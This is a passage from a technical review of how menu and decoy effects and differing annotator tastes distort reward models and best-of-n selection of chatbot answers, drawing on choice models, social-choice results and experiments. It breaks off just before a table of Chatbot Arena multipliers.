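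The rise probably didn't happen only because D took votes that C left to B. D was irrelevant, like B, so it probably got a similar share of top places, about 12%. Even if all of those had gone to B, B would have reached only 24%. The result is also striking because B was the wrong answer, and Huber and colleagues would expect a strong preference for A to hide a decoy's effect.

Still, B may not have gained because C made it look good by comparison. Eickhoff did not ask workers to compare B with C directly, so they may not have noticed that C was worse. Workers who did not know the topic well may instead have thought that the two similar documents confirmed each other, and taken the repetition as a sign of relevance. The paper also does not report how many judgements this comparison used, or whether the difference was statistically significant.

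Eickhoff then collected labels for 4,500 pairs of topics and documents, with three workers for each. The labels matched those of experts 71% of the time when workers ranked documents beside a decoy and only the top one counted as relevant, and 79% of the time when workers judged one document at a time. Ranking models trained on the decoy labels also performed worse in all six comparisons, significantly so in four. However, ranking three documents is a different task from giving a yes or no to one, so the decoys may not have caused the whole difference.

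### Clicks on search results

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for decoys in the records of three laboratory studies in which people used Chinese search engines. They counted a result as having a decoy if a similar but much less relevant result appeared within five places of it on the page. They compared these results with similar ones that had no decoy.

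The table shows how often people clicked on each kind of result. The odds ratios adjust for the result's position on the page, the search task and the person. People rated the usefulness of each result they clicked on a scale from 1 to 4. The published averages count every unclicked result as 0, so the last column shows them divided by the click rate, which gives the average rating of clicked results alone.

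| Participants | Clicked with decoy | Clicked without decoy | Adjusted odds ratio | Rating when clicked, with and without decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 1.44 | 2.6 and 2.3 |
| 50 | 22.7% | 20.7% | 1.24 | 3.8 and 3.8 |
| 28 | 30.6% | 17.5% | 2.41 | 2.0 and 1.4 |

After the adjustment, a decoy was associated with more clicks in all three studies, and each odds ratio was statistically significant. In the 50-participant study, most of the apparent rise in usefulness came from the extra clicks, since people who opened a result rated it about equally useful with or without a decoy.

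The comparison has a serious weakness because Chen and colleagues did not adjust for relevance. A result counted as having a decoy only if it was at least two grades more relevant than a neighbour, which rules out the least relevant results. The results without decoys had no such minimum and could be up to two grades less relevant than the ones they were matched with. People may therefore have clicked more on results with decoys because those results were more relevant.

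In the study with 28 participants, the effect was much larger on the three easier search tasks than on the three harder ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that people think more carefully during hard tasks and so resist the decoy. It is also possible that people working on a hard topic cannot tell which of two similar results is worse.

Even a sound estimate of this kind would be weak evidence about best-of-n, because someone can click on both results without choosing between them. A decoy could raise the clicks and rating of one result without changing which one the person finds more useful. Eickhoff's workers had to put one document first, so that experiment is better evidence about choices among answers.

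### Which answers could act as decoys?

When one model writes sixteen answers to the same question, some of them are likely to be near-copies. In the example of the wine-stained jumper, suppose a third answer repeats the long answer A almost word for word but leaves out the warning about hot water. A reader who sees the two long answers together can quickly tell that A is better. Comparing the third answer with the two-line answer B is harder, because the third has more detail but takes longer to read. If any added answer makes A more popular, it will probably be one like this.

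An answer that told the user to boil the jumper would be less likely to help A. Anyone who knows that hot water shrinks wool would rank it below both A and B, so A would gain no advantage over B. It might even hurt A, because two long answers that disagree about the water temperature could make readers distrust both. The badly spaced logo hurt the well-spaced version in the same way. A reader who did not know about wool would not recognise the boiling answer as worse.

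The kind of difference between the near-copies should matter too. Readers can see differences in length or number of steps as amounts, like the oil in a bottle, while differences in tone are more like differences between typefaces. None of these studies tested whether Brendl and colleagues' rule extends from pictures to prose. If it does, a version of A with two steps missing should make A more popular, while a clumsily worded version in the same tone could make A less popular.

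These effects can change which answer is most popular only if the top two are already close. In Eickhoff's experiment, B gained 23 points and still finished behind A. The logos started at 55 to 45, so a shift of 9 points was enough to change which one was most popular.

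## Can a group's choices depend on the menu when no member's do?

Most of the experiments so far pooled the choices of many people. Pooled choices can violate IIA even if every person has a fixed ranking of the options and always takes the best one available. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, therefore distinguish IIA for individuals from IIA for groups. Menu dependence can be divided the same way. It is individual if one person's preference between two options changes with the menu, and aggregate if the odds between two options in a group's pooled choices change with the menu.

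### A hundred people with fixed rankings

Suppose a hundred people read three answers to a question about how vaccines work. Answer A is long, B is a single sentence, and C is one paragraph. Forty people rank the answers A, C, B; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B. The table shows how many people pick each answer from each menu.

| Menu | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65 | 35 | – |
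| A and C | 40 | – | 60 |
| B and C | – | 35 | 65 |
| A, B and C | 40 | 35 | 25 |

C beats each of A and B in a pairwise choice but gets the fewest picks when all three are offered. When B is added to a menu of A and C, the 35 people who like short answers best switch from C to B. The odds of C to A go from 60:40 to 25:40, so A now leads C even though each person's ranking is the same. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

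C is also the middle option in length, so this is the opposite of a compromise effect. A middle answer wins pairs partly with votes from people whose favourite is missing, and it loses those votes when their favourite is added. Ordinary differences in how much detail people like would therefore hide a compromise effect in pooled data. They probably don't explain why Simonson's calculators gained share when they were the middle option.

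A reward model fitted equally to the three pairs gives C a score of 0.76, A 0.48 and B 0. It predicts the real vote for each pair to within about 3 points. For the full menu, however, the softmax of these scores predicts 45 picks for C, 34 for A and 21 for B. Best-of-n returns C, which wins the pairwise votes but is picked least often from the full menu.

More votes on pairs would not reveal the problem, because a second hundred people could split exactly as the first hundred did on every pair and still choose differently from the full menu. This happens if 60 of them rank the answers C, A, B; 35 rank them B, A, C; and 5 rank them A, C, B. From the full menu, 60 then pick C, 35 pick B and 5 pick A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that different populations can produce identical pairwise votes but different shares of first choices. Pairwise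 votes alone therefore cannot show whether C is the majority's first choice or the least popular of the three.

### How training combines different tastes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such votes ranks options by the average share of votes each wins against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. In the vaccine example, C wins 62.5% of its votes, A 52.5% and B 35%.

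The proof starts from the point where no small change to any score would lower the loss any further. At that point, every option A satisfies

average predicted P(A over j) = average actual P(A over j),

where both averages run over all the rivals j. In the example, the model predicts that the long answer gets 62% of votes against B and 43% against C. These average 52.5%, and so do the real votes of 65% and 40%. Raising an option's score raises all its predicted win rates, so the option with the higher real average must have the higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation back to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

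The proof assumes that annotators compare all pairs equally often and that training can set each option's score freely. Training cannot do this with a neural network, because the network's scores for similar answers move together. In a case Halpern and colleagues describe, the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and training can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

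The Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. The majority would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a low score, even though the minority would gain much more from it than the majority would lose. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably rank answers by their average value to users without information about the annotators.

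### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance. It predicts the chance that A beats B as the chance that a draw from A's distribution is higher than a draw from B's. An answer that people disagree about should get a wide distribution, even with unlimited data.

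They tested the method on a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data with the opposite goal, so that the prompt would not reveal the goal. For models that output a mean and a variance, the answers themselves, rather than hidden context, accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with both. The method detected the disagreement without any information about which goal applied to which vote.

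The distributions also helped in choosing between answers. The researchers collected 187 pairs of answers, each with one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution did so 13% of the time, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68% to 66%.

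A model with a mean and a variance for each answer still can't reliably predict choices from larger menus. It can match all three pairwise votes in the vaccine example exactly, but it then predicts that more than half of the people will pick C from the full menu. That is about right for the second hundred people and badly wrong for the first. The model also treats the scores for different answers as independent, although the people who most like the long answer may be the ones who least like the short one.

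### Changing the comparisons changes the winner

An option's average win rate depends on its rivals. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people's rankings of three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If annotators compare only red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. If they also compare green with both, red beats green by five to none and blue beats green by three to two. Red's average win rate is now 70% and blue's is 60%, so the reward model ranks red first.

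The people's choices do not depend on the menu here, even in aggregate. With or without green, three pick blue and two pick red. Best-of-n would return the wrong colour only because the training data included comparisons with green. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a version of the Borda count that weights each rival by how often it appears in the comparisons. By that formula, red scores higher than blue once green makes up more than a fifth of the options sampled for comparison.

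Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed the reversal in a simulation. They generated 2,048 votes from the five rankings, fitted a reward model to them, and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. When the votes covered only red and blue, the trained model almost always answered blue. When they also covered green, it almost always answered red.

They describe this as a failure of IIA, by which they mean the economist Kenneth Arrow's condition, which has the same name as Luce's. Under Arrow's condition, a group's ranking of two options may depend only on how its members rank those two. Luce's condition is about choice probabilities, so a reward model can satisfy it even if the model's training violates Arrow's.

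The reversal also depends on how developers prepare the votes. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks options by how many rivals they beat, which puts blue first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that training also follows pairwise majorities if a single annotator labels each comparison. Chatbot data is usually labelled this way, so the colour simulation, which has hundreds of votes on each pair, may exaggerate the problem.

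Near-copies can have the same effect as green. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art had the highest average score.

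Their remedy is to give an answer less weight in training when many others are similar to it, and this kept the scores of the three topics roughly stable. But someone has to decide which texts count as similar. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

### Choosing by lottery

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the reward model's ranking with a maximal lottery. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability so that an option drawn at random with those probabilities gets, on average, at least half of the votes against any rival. If one option beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 1. Blue is such an option with or without green, so adding green changes nothing. If the majorities form a cycle with equal margins, each of the three colours gets a probability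 of one third.

They trained a second copy of Gemma towards this lottery. It answered blue almost every time, whether or not the votes covered green. When the votes formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time, while the copy trained with a reward model always answered green. However, the lottery version used the exact vote shares for every pair of colours. With real chatbot answers, a model would have to predict those shares, and choosing among sixteen answers would require predictions for 120 pairs instead of sixteen scores.

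A maximal lottery does not reproduce choices from a menu either. In the vaccine example it always returns C, for both groups of a hundred people. Kim and colleagues object that it also gives everything to a bare majority, so if 51 people prefer one answer and 49 the other, the 49 never get theirs. Adding exact copies of an answer does not change the other answers' probabilities, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding near-copies can, however small the difference.

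### What differing tastes cannot explain

A stable mix of people with fixed rankings can violate IIA and reverse which of two options is chosen more often, but it cannot violate regularity. Anyone who picks A from a menu prefers it to everything else there, so they would still pick A if some of the other options were removed. Adding options therefore cannot increase A's share. The same holds if each person chooses at random according to their own softmax.

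Regularity also determines how much we can infer about a larger menu from pairwise votes. In the vaccine example, A can get at most 40 picks from the full menu, because only 40 people prefer it to C. By the same reasoning, B can get at most 35 and C at most 60. A and B can therefore get at most 75 between them, which leaves at least 25 for C. The two groups of a hundred people are at the two ends of C's range, 25 and 60.

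An attraction effect that violates regularity, like the one in Simonson's beer experiment, therefore needs another cause. Unless the groups differed by chance, some people must have changed their preference between the two beers.

Eickhoff's relevance experiment supports the same conclusion, even though it had no two-option menu. If all workers had fixed rankings, then when the decoy replaced the unrelated document, the irrelevant document B could have gained only the workers who had ranked the unrelated document first. B probably gained more than that.

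These arguments require the same mix of people to face each menu. Tomlinson and colleagues show what can happen when the mix differs, using a population that is three-quarters dog people and one-quarter cat people. Dog people choose a dog over a cat 75% of the time, cat people do so 25% of the time, and neither group ever chooses a fish. If dog people usually see a menu with a fish and cat people usually see one without, the dog's share can be 50% without the fish and 70% with it. It looks as if the fish makes dogs more attractive, but if everyone saw both menus, the dog's share would be 62.5% on each.

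Tomlinson and colleagues think this explains violations of regularity in two surveys of how people in San Francisco travel to work and to the shops. Each person's menu was the set of transport options they had, which probably depends on who they are. Once the researchers accounted for personal characteristics, allowing for menu effects no longer significantly improved predictions. In hotel bookings from Expedia, by contrast, menu effects remained significant after similar adjustments.

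Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning menus at random, but that doesn't show whether an IIA violation comes from individuals or from differences between them. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) recommends testing whether the participants share the same preferences before attributing a violation to the menu. For chatbot answers, the more direct test would be to ask the same people to choose from both the pair and the larger menu.

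## Which choice models allow menu dependence, and what data do they need?

Economists and statisticians have relaxed the softmax in two ways. Correlated random utility models, like the softmax, assume that a chooser takes the option with the highest utility, but they let the utilities of similar options rise and fall together. They can produce the similarity effect but always satisfy regularity. Context models let an option's utility change with the menu, so they can also produce the attraction and compromise effects. Both types add parameters that pairwise votes usually cannot determine.

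### Utilities that rise and fall together

The nested logit sorts similar options into groups, or nests. Write u(j) for the utility of option j, and let λ be a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Each nest has a total N, which is the sum of exp(u(j)/λ) over its members. Then

P(nest) = N^λ / (sum of N^λ over all nests),
P(A within its nest) = exp(u(A)/λ) / N,

and A's share of the whole menu is the product of the two. At λ = 1 this is the softmax. In the pet example, suppose that "dog", "cat" and "feline" all have a utility of 0, and that "cat" and "feline" share a nest. N is 2 for that nest and 1 for "dog". With λ = 0.5, the cat nest has a weight of √2, or 1.41, so "dog" gets 1/2.41, or 41%. As λ approaches 0, "dog" approaches the half that it had against "cat" alone.

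The mixed logit averages several softmaxes, one for each group of people:

P(A | S) = sum over groups g of w(g) × exp u(A, g) / (sum of exp u(j, g) over every option j in S).

Here w(g) is the group's share of the population. Suppose half the people give "dog" a utility of 2 and both cat words 0, and the other half give "dog" 0 and both cat words 2. "Dog" gets 79% of choices in the first group and 6% in the second, which averages to 43%. Tomlinson and Benson (2020) point out in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* that the menu dependence here is only aggregate, because each group satisfies IIA. They also note that a mixed logit with a continuous range of tastes can represent any random utility model.

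The correlated probit draws utilities from a multivariate normal distribution with a mean for each option and a covariance for each pair. A high covariance between two options means that someone who likes one more than average tends to like the other more than average too.

All the models in the table give "dog" and "cat" 50% each when nothing else is on the menu.

| Model | What links "cat" and "feline" | Share of "dog" among all three |
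|---|---|---|
| Softmax | nothing | 33% |
| Nested logit | one nest, λ = 0.5 | 41% |
| Mixed logit | the same people like both | 43% |
| Correlated probit | correlation of 0.9 | 45% |

All these models satisfy regularity, for the same reason that people with fixed rankings do, so none of them can describe Simonson's car example, where adding a decoy raised the smooth car's share.

Pairs carry some information about a nested logit. Within a nest, the log-odds of A over B are (u(A) − u(B))/λ, so a small λ makes votes between two options in the same nest more lopsided than their votes against options outside it would suggest. But "cat" and "feline" are equally good, so votes between them split evenly whatever λ is, and the comparison doesn't help estimate λ. Estimating λ from pairs also assumes that λ is the same on larger menus. Bakshi and colleagues used four language models as judges of chatbot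 answers. For three of them, nest parameters fitted to pairs predicted choices from three answers worse than λ = 1 did.

### Utilities that depend on the menu

The most general context model, the universal logit, replaces the utility u(A) in the softmax with u(A | S), which can take a different value on every menu S. It can fit any choice probabilities, because u(A | S) can be the logarithm of A's share of choices from S. For the same reason, it cannot predict choices from a menu that nobody has chosen from yet.

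Richard Batsell and John Polking made this idea more useful in *A New Class of Market Share Models* (1985) by splitting the effect of the menu into parts. In the version that later researchers use,

u(A | S) = v(A) + sum of v(A | B) over every other option B
+ sum of v(A | B, C) over every pair of other options + ...

The base utility v(A) depends only on A. The term v(A | B) is what the presence of B adds to A's utility, and v(A | B, C) is the extra amount added only when B and C are both present. A researcher can keep the lower-order terms and drop the rest.

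A single interaction term is enough to model a decoy effect. In an example where the base utilities are 0 for the target, 0.2 for the competitor and −3 for the decoy, the decoy's presence adds 0.5 to the target's utility. Without the decoy, the target's share is 1/(1 + exp 0.2), or 45%. With the decoy, the utilities are 0.5, 0.2 and −3, their exponentials are 1.65, 1.22 and 0.05, and the shares are 56%, 42% and 2%. Adding the decoy raises the target's share, which violates regularity, and moves the target ahead of the competitor.

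Pairwise votes cannot reveal this, because each pair yields only one number. The log-odds of target over decoy are

[v(target) + v(target | decoy)] − [v(decoy) + v(decoy | target)] = 3.5,

and the votes show only the total. Suppose instead that the decoy does nothing to the target, but the target's presence takes 0.5 from the decoy. The total is still 3.5, and nothing changes in the other two pairs.

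| Menu | Decoy adds 0.5 to target | Target takes 0.5 from decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Target and competitor | target 45% | target 45% |
| Target and decoy | target 97% | target 97% |
| Competitor and decoy | competitor 96% | competitor 96% |
| All three | target 56%, competitor 42% | target 44%, competitor 54% |

The pairwise votes deviate slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. Adding the log-odds of target over competitor and competitor over decoy gives 3.0, which implies that the target would get 95% of votes against the decoy instead of 97%. But both explanations produce this discrepancy, even though they predict different majority choices from all three options.

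Even choice data from every possible menu cannot distinguish some explanations. The decoy might add 0.5 to the target's utility, or it might subtract 0.5 from the competitor's and have a base utility of −3.5. Both explanations predict the same choice shares in every menu, so the data cannot show whether a decoy draws people to the target or puts them off its competitor. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, therefore report only relative effects, meaning how much the rest of the menu changes the utility gap between two options.

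In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) keep only the base utilities and the effects of single options. For sixteen answers, their model has 239 free parameters, compared with 15 for the softmax and 458,753 for the universal logit. They prove that choices from menus of only one size never determine the parameters, whether that size is two or ten. Choices from all menus of two different sizes do, unless those sizes are two and the total number of options. With sixteen answers, choices from all 120 pairs and all 560 triples would therefore be enough.

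The same researchers tested their model on the San Francisco travel surveys and strongly rejected IIA (p = 10⁻⁷). But the later analysis of these surveys by Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson suggests that the apparent menu effects may have come from differences between travellers.

### Options that nobody has seen before

A model with a separate number for each pair of options works for buses and trains, which appear on many menus. It is no use for a chatbot's answers, most of which are new. Tomlinson and Benson instead describe each option by its features and let the menu change how much each feature matters:

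u(i | S) = (θ + M a(S)) · x(i).

Here x(i) lists the features of option i, θ contains the usual weights, and a(S) is the average of each feature across the menu S. Each entry of the matrix M measures how much the average of one feature changes the weight on another. In the paper's example, a diner cares more about wine when looking at expensive restaurants and more about fast service when looking at cheap ones.

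They fitted the model to seven datasets of choices among hotels, sushi, cars and the shapes of electoral districts. It fitted four of them significantly better than the softmax did. For instance, people who saw hotels with higher star ratings tended to book more expensive ones, though this could also reflect who searches for such hotels.

Allowing for menu dependence improved prediction only slightly for hotels. When the softmax ranked each person's search results, the booked hotel was on average 38.6% of the way down the list. The average was 38.0% with the menu-dependent model and 32.0% with a mixed logit, in which tastes differ between people but do not depend on the menu. However, the menu-dependent model gave the actual bookings a slightly higher overall probability than the mixed logit did.

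One of the four significant results came from data that contained only pairs. This may seem to contradict the finding that pairs cannot determine a context model, but the result relies on an assumption that utility is a straight-line function of the features. Suppose that length is the only feature, and that its weight is 3 minus the average length on the menu, in hundreds of words. Readers with long answers in front of them then care less for length. For two answers of lengths x and y, the gap in utility is

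(3 − (x + y)/2) × (x − y) = (3x − x²/2) − (3y − y²/2).

The right-hand side is the difference between two scores, each of which depends on one answer alone. A reward model that scored every answer at 3x − x²/2 would predict all the pairwise votes perfectly, so nobody could tell from pairwise votes that the menu matters.

The two accounts give different shares once a third answer is added to the menu. Answers of 100, 200 and 400 words have fixed scores of 2.5, 4 and 4, and the softmax of these scores gives shares of 10%, 45% and 45%. But the average length on the full menu is 233 words, so the weight on length is 0.67 and the true shares are 10%, 19% and 71%. The two longer answers tie when people compare them directly, but adding the short one puts the longest far ahead. A reward model can easily learn scores that are a curved function of length, so a good fit to pairs is no evidence against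 this kind of menu dependence.

### Interaction orders in DeepHalo

Tomlinson and Benson's model includes only the effects of the menu's average features. Networks that take all the candidates as input can represent more kinds of effects. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018) built early examples in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*. In many such networks, the effect of one other option can't be distinguished from the joint effect of several. Zhang and colleagues designed DeepHalo to keep these effects separate.

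Zhang and colleagues classify interactions by order, which is the number of other options involved. The base utility has order zero. A first-order interaction is the effect of one other option, as when a decoy raises the utility of its target or a similar option lowers it. A second-order interaction is an effect that two other options have only together, so it never appears in a choice between two options. Zhang and colleagues describe the compromise effect as second-order because an option is in the middle only if there is another option on each side of it.

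DeepHalo starts by turning the features of each option into a list of numbers. A layer then averages these lists across the menu, multiplies the average by a function of each option's own features, and adds the result to that option's list. After one layer, an option's utility can include first-order effects, which depend on each of the other options separately. The next layer averages the updated lists, which adds second-order effects. A developer can therefore limit the order of the effects by limiting the number of layers. In a variant that squares the numbers at each layer, the highest order doubles with each additional layer, so five layers would cover every interaction among sixteen answers.

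The table gives each model's average loss on test data, where the loss is −log of the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose. The models used only the identities of the options on each menu, with no information about the options' features or the people.

| Choices | Softmax | First-order interactions only | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel rooms | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.748 |
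| Travel to the shops | 1.726 | 1.569 | 1.526 |
| Travel to work | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.807 |

First-order interactions account for 70% to 93% of DeepHalo's improvement over the softmax. In the shopping data, a version limited to second-order interactions fitted the training choices almost as well as the unrestricted version (losses of 1.534 and 1.533). If choices among chatbot answers follow the same pattern, a developer would not need to model the joint effects of ten answers. But the travel data come from the same San Francisco surveys, so some of the improvement may again reflect differences between travellers.

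In two further tests, the models used features of the options and the people. On journeys in London, the softmax had a loss of 0.864 and DeepHalo 0.643. RUMnet, a neural network that represents random utility models, reached 0.683. It therefore achieved about four-fifths of DeepHalo's improvement over the softmax without any menu dependence in individuals. On hotel bookings from Expedia, the losses were 2.624 for the softmax, 2.578 for RUMnet and 2.526 for DeepHalo, so RUMnet achieved about half of the improvement. Part of the apparent failure of IIA in such data therefore comes from using utilities that are too simple. The rest is consistent with menu dependence in individuals, although the networks also differ in design.

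### Why pairs cannot reveal correlations

Correlated random utility models raise the same difficulty as context models. If "dog", "cat" and "feline" have normally distributed utilities with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and only the two cat words are correlated, then every pair splits evenly, because the difference between two such utilities is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds at any correlation, so no number of pairwise votes can identify the correlation. But when all three words are on the menu, "dog" is chosen 25% of the time at a correlation of −1, 33% at 0 and 50% at 1.

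*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the zero-mean case as intuition for a general theorem. For any correlated probit model with at least three options, infinitely many others give exactly the same choice probabilities for every pair. These models differ in their other predictions, because the theorem doesn't count models as different if they differ only in scale or by a shift common to all utilities.

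In a probit, the chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their mean utilities divided by the standard deviation of the difference in their utilities. Pairwise votes therefore can't separate the gap from the standard deviation, even when the means are unequal. If A wins 84% of the votes, the gap could be 1 with a standard deviation of 1, or 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A correlated probit for sixteen options also has 134 free parameters, but there are only 120 pairs to estimate them from.

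Best-of-three choices provide information that pairwise votes don't. Pairwise votes fix the ratio of gap to standard deviation for each pair. A is the best of three when it beats both B and C. With the ratios fixed, the probability of this depends only on the correlation between the differences A − B and A − C, and it rises with that correlation. A's share of the best-of-three choices therefore determines the correlation.

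Because (A − B) + (B − C) = A − C, the standard deviations of the three differences are the side lengths of a triangle, and the correlations between the differences determine its angles. The angles give the relative lengths of the sides, and multiplying these lengths by the ratios from the pairwise votes gives the gaps between the means. With more than three options, triangles that share a side put all the estimates on one scale.

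In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) reach a similar conclusion about mixed logits when each person gives one vote. Suppose half of a population prefers longer answers and the other half prefers shorter ones equally strongly. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. The two cases differ once there is a middle option. If each step up in length adds 2 to utility for one half and subtracts 2 for the other, the middle answer gets 12% of the choices, compared with 33% if nobody cares. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one choice per person from three options is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, given enough people and sufficiently varied options. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features.

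Menus of three are useful beyond these models. In the model of *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), a researcher can infer a chooser's ranking of three options from how each option shifts the odds between the other two, and choices from pairs and triples determine all the parameters. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (2026) works out which menus a researcher needs to learn how common particular types of preference are. With three options, if any set of menus is sufficient, there is a unique smallest one. In one of the paper's examples, this set contains the full menu and two of the three pairs.

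Even with a third option, the data cannot always show why people disagree. Annotators must pick an answer even when they have no preference or find the two impossible to compare. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that no statistical method can separate such cases from real differences in preference using only anonymous forced votes on pairs. It proposes letting annotators decline to choose.

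### What does learning correlations cost, and what does it gain?

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also give a method for estimating every mean and covariance of a correlated probit with n options to within ε. It uses on the order of n²/ε² rankings of three options, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can do much better, because each pair of options has to appear together about 1/ε² times. Doubling the number of options or halving the error therefore requires about four times as much data.

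The guarantee depends far more heavily on how evenly matched the options are. Let γ be the probability of the least likely ranking in any triple. The sample size in the guarantee grows as (1/γ)^24, so halving γ multiplies it by about 17 million. This is probably very pessimistic, since the lower bound does not involve γ. But a small γ can still be a real difficulty, because if one answer is so bad that almost nobody chooses it, the data contain little information about how its utility depends on the other answers offered.

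In simulations, training on triples instead of pairs could greatly improve predictions. Each model predicted a simulated person's preference between two options from that person's ranking of four others. When the means were all zero and the correlations strong, the softmax and a probit trained on pairs did no better than guessing, while a probit trained on choices from three options was right 79% of the time.

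The benefit was much smaller on real rankings and ratings of sushi, jokes and films. Across sixteen comparisons, training on triples instead of pairs raised the probit's accuracy by between 1 and 5 percentage points. But the softmax, which has no correlations, usually did just as well as the probit trained on triples. The probit had a clear lead only on the sushi data in which everyone had ranked every item, where its accuracy was 68% and the softmax's was 66%. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that some items in these data are much more popular than others, so modelling correlations adds little. They also derived the choices from each person's ratings or ranking, so the data could not contain menu dependence in any individual's choices.

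Whether the correlations matter also depends on how many items are on the menu. The researchers used each model to design short sushi menus that maximize average utility when each person takes their favourite item. For a menu of one, every model gave fatty tuna. For a menu of two, the softmax gave two kinds of tuna, while the probit trained on triples replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to different people than tuna does.

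In any correlated probit, answer A beats answer B in a majority of votes exactly when A has the higher mean utility, whatever the correlations. A developer who wants best-of-n to return the answer with the highest mean utility therefore needs only accurate pairwise votes. The developer needs choices from sets of three answers when the goal is to return the answer that most people would pick from the whole menu.

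### How much data does a test of IIA need?

Before fitting any of these models, a developer might want to test whether IIA fails. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proves a lower limit on the number of choices any test needs to detect every violation of a given size. That number grows at least in proportion to √d/δ², apart from factors that depend on how the menus overlap. Here δ is the distance between the true choice probabilities and the nearest ones that satisfy IIA, and d is the total size of all menus in the test.

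For a test that covers every possible menu, this limit grows exponentially with the number of options, roughly doubling with every two added, because a violation could be confined to a few menus and the test has to be able to find it anywhere. With sixteen options, d is about 524,000, or 1,920 if the test covers only pairs and triples. For pairs alone, the required number of choices grows only in proportion to the number of options, but such a test checks just the product rule and misses any violation on larger menus.

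Older tests avoid the exponential data requirement by looking for particular violations. The best-known test removes an option and checks whether the estimated utilities of the others change. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which tests of this sort often rejected IIA in data that satisfied it, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it in data that violated it. The context model of Seshadri and colleagues gives a more reliable test. In their simulations with six options, it wrongly rejected IIA slightly less than 5% of the time, as intended, while a test based on the universal logit made this error much more often unless the dataset was large. However, their test can miss violations that involve several other options jointly.

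Checking one suspected reversal takes far less data. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40 in a pair, and a third answer, C, would take 20% of the choices from the larger menu. If adding C makes A and B equally popular, a study needs about 440 people per menu for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold, by a standard calculation. If C only narrows the split to 55 to 45, the study needs about 1,700 per menu. A reversal moves the odds past even, so a study large enough to detect a tie can also detect the changes that would make best-of-n miss the menu favourite.

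## Are choices among AI-written answers menu-dependent?

People have voted on millions of pairs of AI-written answers, but there is little evidence about larger menus, and most of it comes from language models acting as judges. Those judges show a small similarity effect when researchers pool their choices over many prompts. It is much less clear whether the effect occurs among answers to a single prompt, which is the kind of menu best-of-n selects from.

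### Votes between related chatbots

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one or declare a tie. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes to give each chatbot one score on its leaderboard. In November 2026, Bakshi and colleagues tested whether one score is enough, using 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots from 2023 and 2024.

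If a single score per chatbot is enough to explain the votes, the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C. We can then use votes against shared opponents to predict how two chatbots will do against each other. Those votes predict that Meta's Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B 60.3% of the time (log-odds of 0.42). It won 64.7% (log-odds of 0.61) of the 7,797 votes between them that were not ties.

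The researchers measured such discrepancies with a multiplier k:

log-odds of A over B = k × (r(A) − r(B)).

Here r(A) is the score of chatbot A, and k is set to 1 for unrelated chatbots. When k is 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%, and 55% becomes 57%. The table gives k for related chatbots with 95% intervals, excluding ties.

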